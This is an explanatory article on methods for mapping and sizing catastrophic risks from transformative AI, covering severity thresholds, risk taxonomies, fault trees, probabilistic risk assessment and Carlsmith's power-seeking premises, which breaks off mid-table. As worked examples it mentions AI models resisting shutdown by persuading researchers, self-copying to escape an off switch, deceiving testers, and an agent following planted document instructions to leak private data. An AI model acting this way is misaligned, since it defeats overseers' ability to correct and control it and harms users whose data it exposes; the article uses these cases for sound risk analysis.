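# Mapping and sizing the largest risks from transformative AI: methods and their limits

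## What does it mean to map and size the largest risks from transformative AI?

Risk assessment for transformative AI is the attempt to work out how very powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe, how likely each catastrophe is, and how much harm it would do. The field is young and borrows most of its tools. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to at least five research traditions, including the safety engineering of nuclear plants and aircraft, the philosophical literature on catastrophic AI risk, and the methods companies use to quantify the risk of cyberattacks. These traditions use terms differently, so the definitions have to come first. In finance, for example, "risk" may refer to uncertainty about returns, while safety engineers mean the probability of an event together with its consequences (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025,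 *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has used the term since 2016. Readers kept taking it to mean something much smaller, like what people call a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019). The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

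This definition identifies transformative AI by its effect. It doesn't specify how the AI works, whether there is one system or many, or which tests it would pass, so no test score can show in advance that a system qualifies. The effect may also come later than the technology that causes it. Muehlhauser compares this to 1810, when the transformation that followed may already have been all but guaranteed, although most of it had not yet happened. Researchers who want evidence today mostly study the most capable existing systems, known as frontier models, and extrapolate from them.

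### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list the pathways to harm that most worry the same grantmaker: extreme misuse, such as the design of bioweapons or the entrenchment of an authoritarian regime; the loss of human control over AI agents; and changes in military and information systems too fast for governments to manage. The harm from each could be small or enormous. Risk researchers therefore need to define a catastrophe as harm above a stated severity threshold, and the thresholds in use differ by many orders of magnitude.

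*California SB 53* (2025), which became law in September 2025, sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's copy, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

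The MIT Delphi study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in several rounds, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. These experts rated harm on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", began at 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. MIT's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example of intangible harm. A forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute used a still higher threshold, asking about events that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

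| Where the threshold applies | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident, of a kind the law lists |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Comparable intangible harm also counts; five-year horizon |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million deaths | None | Deaths fall within five years |

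The Delphi study's death threshold is 20,000 times California's, and the tournament's is about 800 times the Delphi study's. Two probabilities of "catastrophe" that look contradictory may therefore be based on different definitions in the table.

People set these thresholds and sometimes change them. According to a California Assembly committee's summary, an earlier version of SB 53 required death or serious injury to more than 100 people. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing showed that some AI-related risks already do more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left a gap in their scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for the level "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They also concede that the harms they place at the same level may not be equivalent. For example, a lasting worldwide authoritarian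 regime shares a level with 1 million deaths but might belong with 100 million.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining it as extinction alone, partly because humanity is bound to go extinct eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe. Extinction after humanity had survived as long as physics allows would hardly be a catastrophe. The narrower definition also leaves out a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever escape.

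A drawback of the wider definition is that "prospects" depends on what one values. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of this field, describes an influential approach on which a future with the most advanced technology possible could hold enormous value, and any failure to realise that value fully counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who rejects this view might not consider a stable, contented future with modest technology a catastrophe. Forecasters can avoid this disagreement by asking about something countable, such as whether the human population will fall below 5,000, which was the tournament's definition of "extinction".

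### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Most of these definitions presuppose an event with a date. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, explicitly treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact until they cross a critical threshold. Each of these disruptions is far from existential, and most are familiar as ethical or social risks of AI. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that accumulative routes are neglected because of the way many participants in AI safety debates picture the causal mechanism, and that including these routes makes the models more complicated.

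The distinction affects what a study can detect. SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, so a slow erosion of institutions falls outside its definition however much damage it does. The tournament's five-year window has a similar effect. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, twice the required share, but did so over decades, so neither would clearly qualify. A slow pathway can be missing from an estimate because someone judged it improbable or because the question's definition excluded it.

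### Three questions about risk

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers, gave the definition of risk on which much of this work rests. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis is an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Write *s* for a scenario, *p* for its probability and *x* for the damage it does. Each scenario then gives a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

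R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Mapping here means identifying what can happen, and sizing means estimating how likely each scenario is (*p*) and how severe its consequences would be (*x*). Touzet and colleagues call these scenario building and risk estimation. They argue that neither is much use alone, because a comprehensive picture of the risk requires scenarios, and choosing between trade-offs requires estimates.

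Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 1 million. Multiplying gives 10 expected deaths for each, but a government might accept one and forbid the other. If no two scenarios can describe the same event, an analyst can sort them by damage and add up their probabilities from the worst downward to get the chance of damage at least as great as any chosen level. Plotting these sums against the level of damage produces a risk curve. A severity threshold like those in the table corresponds to only one point on the curve.

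The list of scenarios can never be complete, as critics of early nuclear risk studies complained. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category, "other", for everything the analyst has not thought of, and asking what probability to assign it. They admit that this looks like a trick, but it turns the complaint into a quantity that people can estimate from evidence, beginning with the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. That fact is weaker evidence for a new technology than for an old one because the record is shorter.

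A hazard is a source of possible harm, and people easily mistake it for the risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and a liner, but crossing it in the rowboat is much riskier. In their notation, a hazard is the list of scenarios and damages without the probabilities. For AI, the typical hazard is a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. Touzet and colleagues criticize published attempts to estimate AI risk because they largely stop at measuring capabilities. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, since harm also depends on who uses the system, against which target, and which defences hold.

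### What a probability refers to

Even when the scenario and threshold are fixed, a risk figure can mean several different things. For example, it may be the total risk or only the part that AI adds. The total risk of an engineered pandemic includes attacks that people could carry out without AI. The baseline risk is what would exist without the AI system in question, and the uplift is the increase the system causes. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 1% without the system and 1.3% with it, the uplift would be 0.3 percentage points. Attributing the total risk of 1.3% to the system would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

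SB 53 writes a version of this idea into law. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and information it outputs does not count if the public could get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook that gives the same information, but not to a rival's foundation model. If every developer could use the others' models as its baseline, each would show almost no uplift, even though together they might have caused a great deal. Baselines are also hard to measure, and Touzet and colleagues note that data on the world without AI assistance are often missing too.

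Another ambiguity is between conditional and unconditional probability. "If transformative AI arrives by 2050, the chance of catastrophe is 10%" is conditional. To get an unconditional figure one also needs the chance of arrival, and the chance of catastrophe if it does not arrive. With C for catastrophe and T for the arrival of transformative AI:

P(C) = P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)

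If the chance of arrival were 40%, the conditional 10% would add only 4 percentage points to the total. Two people can agree on the conditional risk but give very different total estimates because they disagree about timing.

The probabilities in the MIT Delphi study are also conditional. Experts gave one set for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards, and another for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. To use either set as a forecast, one must also know which course the world will take. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts, and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies.

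Then there is time. A risk can simply be the probability of failure within a given time frame, as Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, and a figure without a time frame has no definite meaning. Some studies give a chance per year and others a chance by 2030 or 2100. To convert one into the other, let *p* be the chance of catastrophe in any one year. The chance of a safe year is 1 − p. If *p* stays constant and the years are independent of each other, the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

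1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 0.2% a year over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 gives a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.998⁷⁴, or about 14%. Multiplying 0.2% by 74 gives 14.8%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. At 2% a year, it gives an impossible 148% instead of the correct 78%.

Neither assumption suits transformative AI very well. The yearly chance might rise as systems gain dangerous capabilities and fall again if safeguards improve. An analyst who expects this can give each year its own *p* and multiply the yearly chances of safety together. The independence assumption raises a deeper problem, which depends on the kind of uncertainty *p* represents.

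### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world itself, like the roll of a fair die, while epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, like not knowing whether a die is loaded. Further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. Historical data are lacking, outside researchers often have no access to the models' internal parameters, and developers train these systems on huge quantities of data, without a blueprint that anyone could use to predict their behaviour.

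The difference changes the arithmetic above. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a danger is illusory and could never cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is real and has a 2% chance of causing one each year. The analyst's probability of a catastrophe in the coming year is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%, as before. Over 74 years, a real danger would have a 78% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the analyst's probability is 10% of 78%, or just under 8%, and the formula's 14% is far too high. The years are not independent for the analyst, because each safe year is slight evidence that the danger is illusory.

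Kaplan and Garrick thought that people can assign a probability even to something that will happen once or never. They distinguished probability from frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials and can be measured. A probability expresses a state of knowledge, and frequencies help calibrate it. For example, if a basket holds 1,000 numbered coupons, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower, and you can have the same confidence about a horse race or a war. On this view, a lack of data is no reason to avoid probability, which they describe as "the science of handling the lack of data". But the number then describes the person's information as much as the world, so someone who knows more may reasonably give a different one.

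### Why nobody can count past catastrophes

Analysts can estimate the risk of familiar dangers from how often they have occurred. A motor insurer, for example, can get a reasonable estimate of next year's accident rate by dividing last year's accidents by the number of cars on the road. This works when there have been many accidents and next year will resemble the last.

Transformative AI has not arrived, and no AI system has killed a million people, so there are no past cases to count at the higher thresholds. Some of the risks in the MIT Delphi study have partial precedents, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about others, including dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They note that subjective estimates are especially hard to calibrate without historical base rates.

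A longer record would not settle the matter either, because both the systems and the people who misuse them change. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into handing over passwords. An attacker who has failed 100 times designs the next attempt differently, so a defender who extrapolates from those failures will underestimate the chance of a breach.

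Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to learn from, so they broke a disaster down into smaller failures to which they could assign probabilities. This method assumes that engineers can say beforehand, at least broadly, how a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues think it suits frontier AI poorly, because frontier AI has general-purpose abilities, works in open-ended settings and produces outputs by a logic that nobody can fully inspect. AI risk analysts therefore have to build a list of scenarios before they can put a number on any of them.

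## How are the routes to catastrophe found and mapped?

An analyst can start a list of scenarios by collecting dangers that others have already described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, did this for published classifications of AI risk. They searched academic databases, applied inclusion rules they had set in advance, followed citations in both directions from the documents they found, and asked the people who wrote them to suggest more. This gave them 43 documents. By March 2025 they had added 22 more, and their public database, hosted by MIT, held 1,612 risks from 65 classifications.

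To sort these risks, they started with the existing classification that fitted best, tried to place every risk in it, and changed the categories wherever a risk didn't fit. They repeated this until they could code the whole database. Some existing classifications sorted risks by cause, with categories such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others sorted them by hazard or harm, such as the use of AI to make weapons. They could not merge the two kinds, so they built two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, from discrimination to failures of AI safety, divided into 24 subdomains.

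Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, so their totals describe what people have written about AI risk. They coded 41% of the risks as caused by AI systems and 39% as caused by humans, and 62% as occurring after deployment and 13% before. Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries and competition between AI developers or states for 1%, but these percentages measure how often authors list a risk, not how dangerous it is.

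Such a list also doesn't show how one entry leads to another. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen. The attack belongs under misuse, the AI's skill at biology under dangerous capabilities, and the lack of regulation under governance failure, so one pathway's event, hazard and background condition are listed in three separate places. As Jackson and colleagues note, many of the repository's entries also overlap, so counting entries doesn't give the number of scenarios.

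A classification can still reveal a gap if it is laid out as a table with a different question on each axis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes a table by Google DeepMind researchers with technical causes of misaligned goals on one axis and paths to existential catastrophe on the other. The researchers filled most cells with published scenarios, but put only a question mark in two cells about interactions between several AI systems.

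### From categories to pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts with categories of risk and then adds the sequence of events that the categories leave out. It covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. It describes each on seven dimensions, shown here for two of the six.

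| Dimension | What the analyst decides | CBRN weapons | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Competent in Chin's summary, variable in his text |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause it | Humans | Variable |
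| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it, or several interacting | Single agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes form a chain, or involve feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spills over | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | First-order in Chin's summary, variable in his text |

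The dimensions are meant to help people find safeguards that suit a whole class of risks. For example, checking customers' identities may help against any intentional misuse. But the ratings involve a good deal of judgement, as Chin acknowledges, and in two places his text contradicts his summary. He also rates CBRN weapons as "internalized", which is odd because most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with the attack.

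In the second stage he names a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk and draws a flowchart between them. His biological example runs as follows:

1. A developer builds and releases a biological design tool, an AI system that researchers could also use for medicine. This is the hazard.
2. A malicious actor uses the tool to help design a dangerous biological agent.
3. The actor produces the agent.
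4. The actor releases it. This is the event.
5. The agent injures and kills large numbers of people. This is the consequence.

Each step is a place to intervene. A developer could limit the tool's abilities before step 1, while a government could prepare for a pandemic to reduce the deaths at step 5. The steps also help analysts see what AI changes. Chin knew of no credible claim that AI had suggested a new route to a bioweapon, so he treats AI mainly as something that makes the known steps easier. For comparison, he cites the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. According to investigators, the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, harvest and dry the spores. An analyst can ask which of these requirements an AI system could supply.

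Chin draws only one scenario for each risk and gives no probabilities or severities. The scenarios also vary in detail. Arguments for sudden loss of control seldom describe the physical steps, so for this risk he adapts a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones.

### Techniques from other industries

Koessler and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, looked for techniques that AI companies could borrow. They collected more than 100 from an international standard on risk assessment and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped those that cover only business risks or neglect rare, extreme events, along with many that engineers use to test hardware. Five of the ten they kept illustrate particularly well the different ways analysts can search for a route to harm.

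Scenario analysis works forward from the forces that shape the future. A group picks a few important trends or events, combines them in every consistent way and discusses the risks in each combination. For instance, regulation might be strict or weak, and companies might or might not release their best models openly. That gives four futures, and the group would probably worry most about misuse in the one with weak regulation and open models. This stops a company from planning for a single future, and the scenarios can later serve as warning signs if events begin to match them. But there is little evidence that the scenarios come true, and the technique includes no way to choose the forces, so a group that overlooks an important one will also miss the futures that depend on it.

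The fishbone method works backward from an unwanted event to its causes. The analyst writes the event at the head of a diagram, draws a "bone" for each category of cause, and keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest using it before testing a model that might try to avoid being shut down. One bone could cover the researchers, whom the model might persuade to leave it running, and another the test procedure, which might leave nobody watching during a change of shift. The method is quick and less likely than plain brainstorming to miss a cause. But each bone is a simple chain, so the diagram can't represent two causes that strengthen each other.

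A bow tie analysis combines a fault tree, which works backward from an event to its causes, with an event tree, which works forward to its consequences, and adds the safeguards on each side. If the event in the middle is "a model copies itself during training", the causes on the left might include the model gaining access to extra hardware. Preventive controls, such as requiring several people to approve access, sit between the causes and the event. The right side shows consequences, such as copies that escape the off switch, and the controls that limit them, such as automatic detection of copies. The diagram makes a missing safeguard easy to spot. However, it shows the safeguards as separate, although one stolen administrator's account might disable several of them. Some finished diagrams also need protection, because an attacker could use them as a guide.

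Cross-impact analysis maps connections between events by asking experts for the probability of each event on its own, and then its probability if each of the others in turn occurs. Ten events require 10 estimates of the first kind and 90 of the second. Software then checks whether the estimates are consistent. Suppose the experts give a 50% chance that a rival releases a new model and a 10% chance that a new funding round happens, but a 40% chance of the funding round if the rival releases its model. The chance of both would be 40% of 50%, or 20%, which is impossible because the funding round has only a 10% chance overall. Once the estimates are consistent, the software can generate likely futures and show which events influence the others most.

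Kilian and colleagues used the technique to generate AI scenarios and found four clusters with different risks, including one in which power passes from states to leading AI companies. The full process can take months, and Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of its accuracy. They also warn that the Monte Carlo simulations (repeated random draws) that usually produce the futures concentrate on the most likely outcomes and may neglect catastrophes.

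System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when no single part breaks. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong for the context, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. In an aviation example, the flight crew doesn't brake by hand when the automatic brake has failed. One possible cause of the failure is a momentary drop to zero in the wheel-speed signal, which gives the brake's controllers false information about the plane.

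For AI, the loss might be a model's escape from human control, the control action a shutdown, and the feedback a set of tests during training. If the model deceives the testers, the engineers may never order the shutdown even though the switch works. STPA can find problems like this that a search for broken parts would miss. But it is complicated, takes a long time to learn and has no standard procedure. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but others dispute this, and it may find different causes rather than more. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complicated cases.

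### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

A more ambitious approach combines many of these techniques in one procedure and gives each scenario a rough size. It is based on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear engineers use to break a disaster down into smaller failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns PRA into instructions and a spreadsheet for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. The procedure favors breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" often matters more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

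To find hazards, the assessors start with four categories of the AI system's "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about a field, such as biology. Affordances are the inputs and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are where harm occurs, namely individuals, society and the biosphere. Each category branches into narrower groups and ends in individual hazards. The assessors go through the branches in turn, so they have to consider parts of the system that nobody had worried about. The hazards listed are only examples, and the assessors add others that suit the system, drawing on sources such as the MIT repository.

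Assessors examine each aspect in three ways. In one of these, bottleneck analysis, they hold every other aspect fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this one reached the highest level plausible for the system. For planning, for example, they ask how good it must be before the system could manipulate people strategically.

Competence-incompetence analysis looks for harm a system could cause by doing a task well, as well as by doing it badly. A system might carry out a cyberattack well or make a medical diagnosis badly. It might also plan skilfully but understand side effects poorly, and so efficiently carry out an unsafe plan. Wisakanto and colleagues think harmful competence is harder to test for because testers have no list of all the harmful things a system could do well. They also expect it to cause the larger harms.

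Finally, the assessors can look at pairs of aspects to find harms that neither aspect would make possible alone. Larger combinations matter too. For example, advanced reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that would be impossible if any of the three were missing. There are too many larger combinations to check them all, so the assessors rely on known threats and their own ideas.

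**Tracing pathways.** The assessors then trace each hazard to a harm. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, the pathway starts with an AI agent's ability to add outside documents to the store of information it consults. An attacker can plant a document with hidden instructions. The agent files the document and later retrieves it while answering a routine question. It then follows the instructions and sends private data to someone who should not have it, so the harm is a breach of confidentiality.

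In forward tracing, assessors start with the ability to add documents and work out where it could lead. In backward tracing, they start with the breach and look for what could have caused it, which might turn up quite different routes, such as a user who tricks the agent directly. Doing both gives a partial check on coverage. If the backward search ends at a capability that the assessors dismissed as harmless in the forward search, they know they missed something.

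**Rating scenarios.** Each scenario gets a severity level from 1 (marginal harm) to 6 (global catastrophe), defined in terms of deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other dimensions. It also gets a likelihood level from 0 to 8 for a stated time frame. Level 8 means odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and level 0 means odds longer than 1 to a trillion. Levels 1 to 8 together span 12 powers of ten, so some cover more than a factor of ten. The bands are deliberately wide because an exact probability for something unprecedented would suggest a precision that nobody has.

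To choose a likelihood level, the assessors estimate the steps of the pathway separately. In a simplified misuse scenario,

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

One scenario can have several pairs of ratings. For example, an attack on a power grid might be fairly likely to cause a short blackout and much less likely to cause a long one. The pairs correspond roughly to points on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. The assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Teams use a procedure adapted from the Delphi method. Members first work independently, then compare their reasons wherever their ratings differ widely. If well-justified differences remain, the team keeps the highest rating to avoid underestimating the risk.

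The spreadsheet uses a fixed table to convert each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card gives the highest level in each group of aspects and the highest overall, along with a description of the system and the assumptions behind the assessment. It also groups the scenarios under six kinds of breakdown, including failures of governance, infrastructure and public health. The report card comes with a grid that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of every scenario with the reasons for its ratings.

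Reporting the maximum keeps one very dangerous scenario from being hidden by an average. But the overall level is the same whether one scenario or 50 are at level 6, even though the chance that at least one happens may be much greater with 50. The overall level is therefore useful for drawing attention to the worst scenario found, but it can't serve as an estimate of total risk. Estimating the total requires going back to the log and working out how the scenarios overlap.

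It is also unclear how closely two teams' assessments of the same system would agree. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to test how consistent assessments are and how well they cover hazards, and the 2025 version of their spreadsheet was an early release in its first user tests. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of Jackson's co-authors, so this isn't an independent judgment.

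### When is the list complete?

All these methods can add scenarios to a list, but none can show whether the list is long enough. On average, the documents in the MIT repository mention only 8 of its 24 risk subdomains, and the most thorough mentions 19. Combining the documents covers more risks, but still leaves out any that nobody has written about.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and AI governance to identify the open questions in AI risk modelling. Their 2026 report, which concentrates on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and some forms of loss of control, finds no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Cybersecurity is the best mapped of these fields and has a public catalogue of attackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK, but coverage is still only partial. There is no equivalent catalogue for CBRN weapons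 or loss of control. Some analysts select representative scenarios by varying the actor, the target and the method of attack. This makes omissions easier to notice, but someone still has to think of the possibilities.

The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. If an analyst examines five routes to a catastrophe and there are 20, the other 15 can only add to the total. Such an estimate may still show which of the five routes matters most or which safeguard would help more, but it is much weaker evidence that a system is safe enough to release.

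An incomplete list of scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are sound. Suppose an analyst puts the listed scenarios at 2% in total, when a better-informed analyst would put them at 0.5%, and the missing scenarios add another 1%. The full risk is then 1.5%, which is below the supposed lower bound because the overestimate is larger than the omission. This could easily happen if the method always keeps the highest rating, or if the analyst counts one event twice under two scenarios.

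Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category at least reserves some probability for missing scenarios. An analyst might choose the amount by looking at how many new scenarios the latest round of searching produced, and would have reason to reserve more if each round still turned up serious ones. This judgement relies on the search, so it can fail if everyone searching shares a blind spot.

### Gradual and interacting harms

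A likely blind spot is harm that doesn't arrive through a chain of distinct events. Koessler and Schuett consider the fishbone method and bow ties unsuitable for competition between AI companies because neither can show feedback. Chin's format has the same difficulty. It includes an "event", but he notes that environmental harm is continuous and has no single trigger, and that any event could trigger geopolitical conflict. In his pathway for gradual loss of control, AI displaces human workers until people can't afford their basic needs. The sequence makes sense, but it includes little about how governments, companies and voters would react along the way, and their reactions might decide the outcome.

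This worry is stronger for the accumulative catastrophes Kasirzadeh describes, because an analyst who examines the small disruptions one at a time might correctly rate each as minor and still miss the catastrophe they cause together. There are also too many combinations to check, since the repository's 24 subdomains alone make 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three.

The best reply is that a step in a pathway can be a change in the state of a society, such as "most hospitals now depend on this system", rather than a sudden event. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a vocabulary for such changes, which they call propagation operators. In one of their examples, an AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses for a certain group of patients. The small harms add up as more doctors use the system (accrual). Other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, so the errors no longer cancel out (correlation).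 Medical practice then adapts to the systems and comes to rely on them (entrainment), until the health of the whole group suffers. Although no step is dramatic, the analyst can still write the pathway down, assess the evidence for each step and look for places to interrupt it.

Feedback can fit into this format too if the analyst dates each step. Suppose one company shortens its safety tests this year, a rival responds by shortening its own next year, and the first company cuts further the year after. The dates turn what would otherwise be a loop into a sequence in which every arrow points forward in time. Analysts can also draw the loop itself using causal mapping, another technique that Koessler and Schuett recommend. A group draws arrows between events and then searches the map for loops. One such map of AI regulation shows how ineffective rules could reduce public support for new ones.

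Stepwise methods can represent gradual harm, but it remains harder to size and easier to leave out. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against fixed defences. Adding dates and reactions is technically feasible, but it requires many more estimates and increases the uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mostly on structured expert judgement for the social steps in a pathway, because distant social effects are hard to measure. They also make the analysis of interactions and propagation optional, so an organisation short of time can complete a report card without it.

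## How does breaking a risk into steps give a probability?

In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees on a complex engineered system, and cite it as an inspiration for risk models of AI.

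An event tree works forward from a first failure. Suppose the pipe that carries a reactor's coolant breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails after 1 in 100 breaks, and the containment building fails after 1 in 10 of those cooling failures. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives, for any year, about 990 chances in a million of a break that does no further damage, 9 in a million of a damaged core inside an intact building, and 1 in a million of a release of radiation. Each ending is a scenario with a probability and a level of damage, the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk.

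A fault tree works backward from an outcome such as damage to a reactor core. Logic gates show which combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events could produce it, and each kind of gate has its own rule for combining probabilities.

### AND gates and OR gates

Under an AND gate, the outcome happens only if every event below the gate happens, so the analyst multiplies. Suppose that to black out a city, a group must obtain a capable AI system (30%), use it to get into the power company's network (40%), and then get past the operators' defences (25%). The chance of all three is

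0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3%

This is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% has to be the chance that a group that already has the AI system gets into the network. Such a group may be more skilled than most, so the figure for an average group could be too low.

Under an OR gate, any one of the events is enough. If three independent routes lead to the same outcome, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, the calculation is the one used earlier for a run of years, 1 minus the chance that none of them happens:

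1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.097, or 9.7%

Adding the three gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two or more routes occur together. This shortcut, too, fails for larger probabilities.

Wrongly assuming independence causes a larger error under an AND gate. Suppose a company has two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if a single cause produces every failure, they fail together 10% of the time and the second safeguard adds nothing. This could happen if both were AI monitors built on the same underlying model, with the same blind spot. If a shared fault disables both safeguards just 2% of the time, and their other failures are independent, both fail about 2.7% of the time, and the shared fault causes three-quarters of those double failures. Touzet and colleagues complain that published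 attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

A finished tree also shows which repairs are worth making. Engineers look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome. Suppose an attacker can succeed either by defeating both of the company's safeguards or by stealing one administrator's password. Defeating both safeguards is one cut set, and stealing the password is another. If the chance of a stolen password is 3%, no improvement to the safeguards can bring the total risk below 3%.

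### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of an AND gate on existential risk from AI is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written for Open Philanthropy. It considers the worry that AI systems will seek power over people and permanently take control from them. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make plans and carry them out. Strategic awareness means that they understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

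He gives each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
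| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
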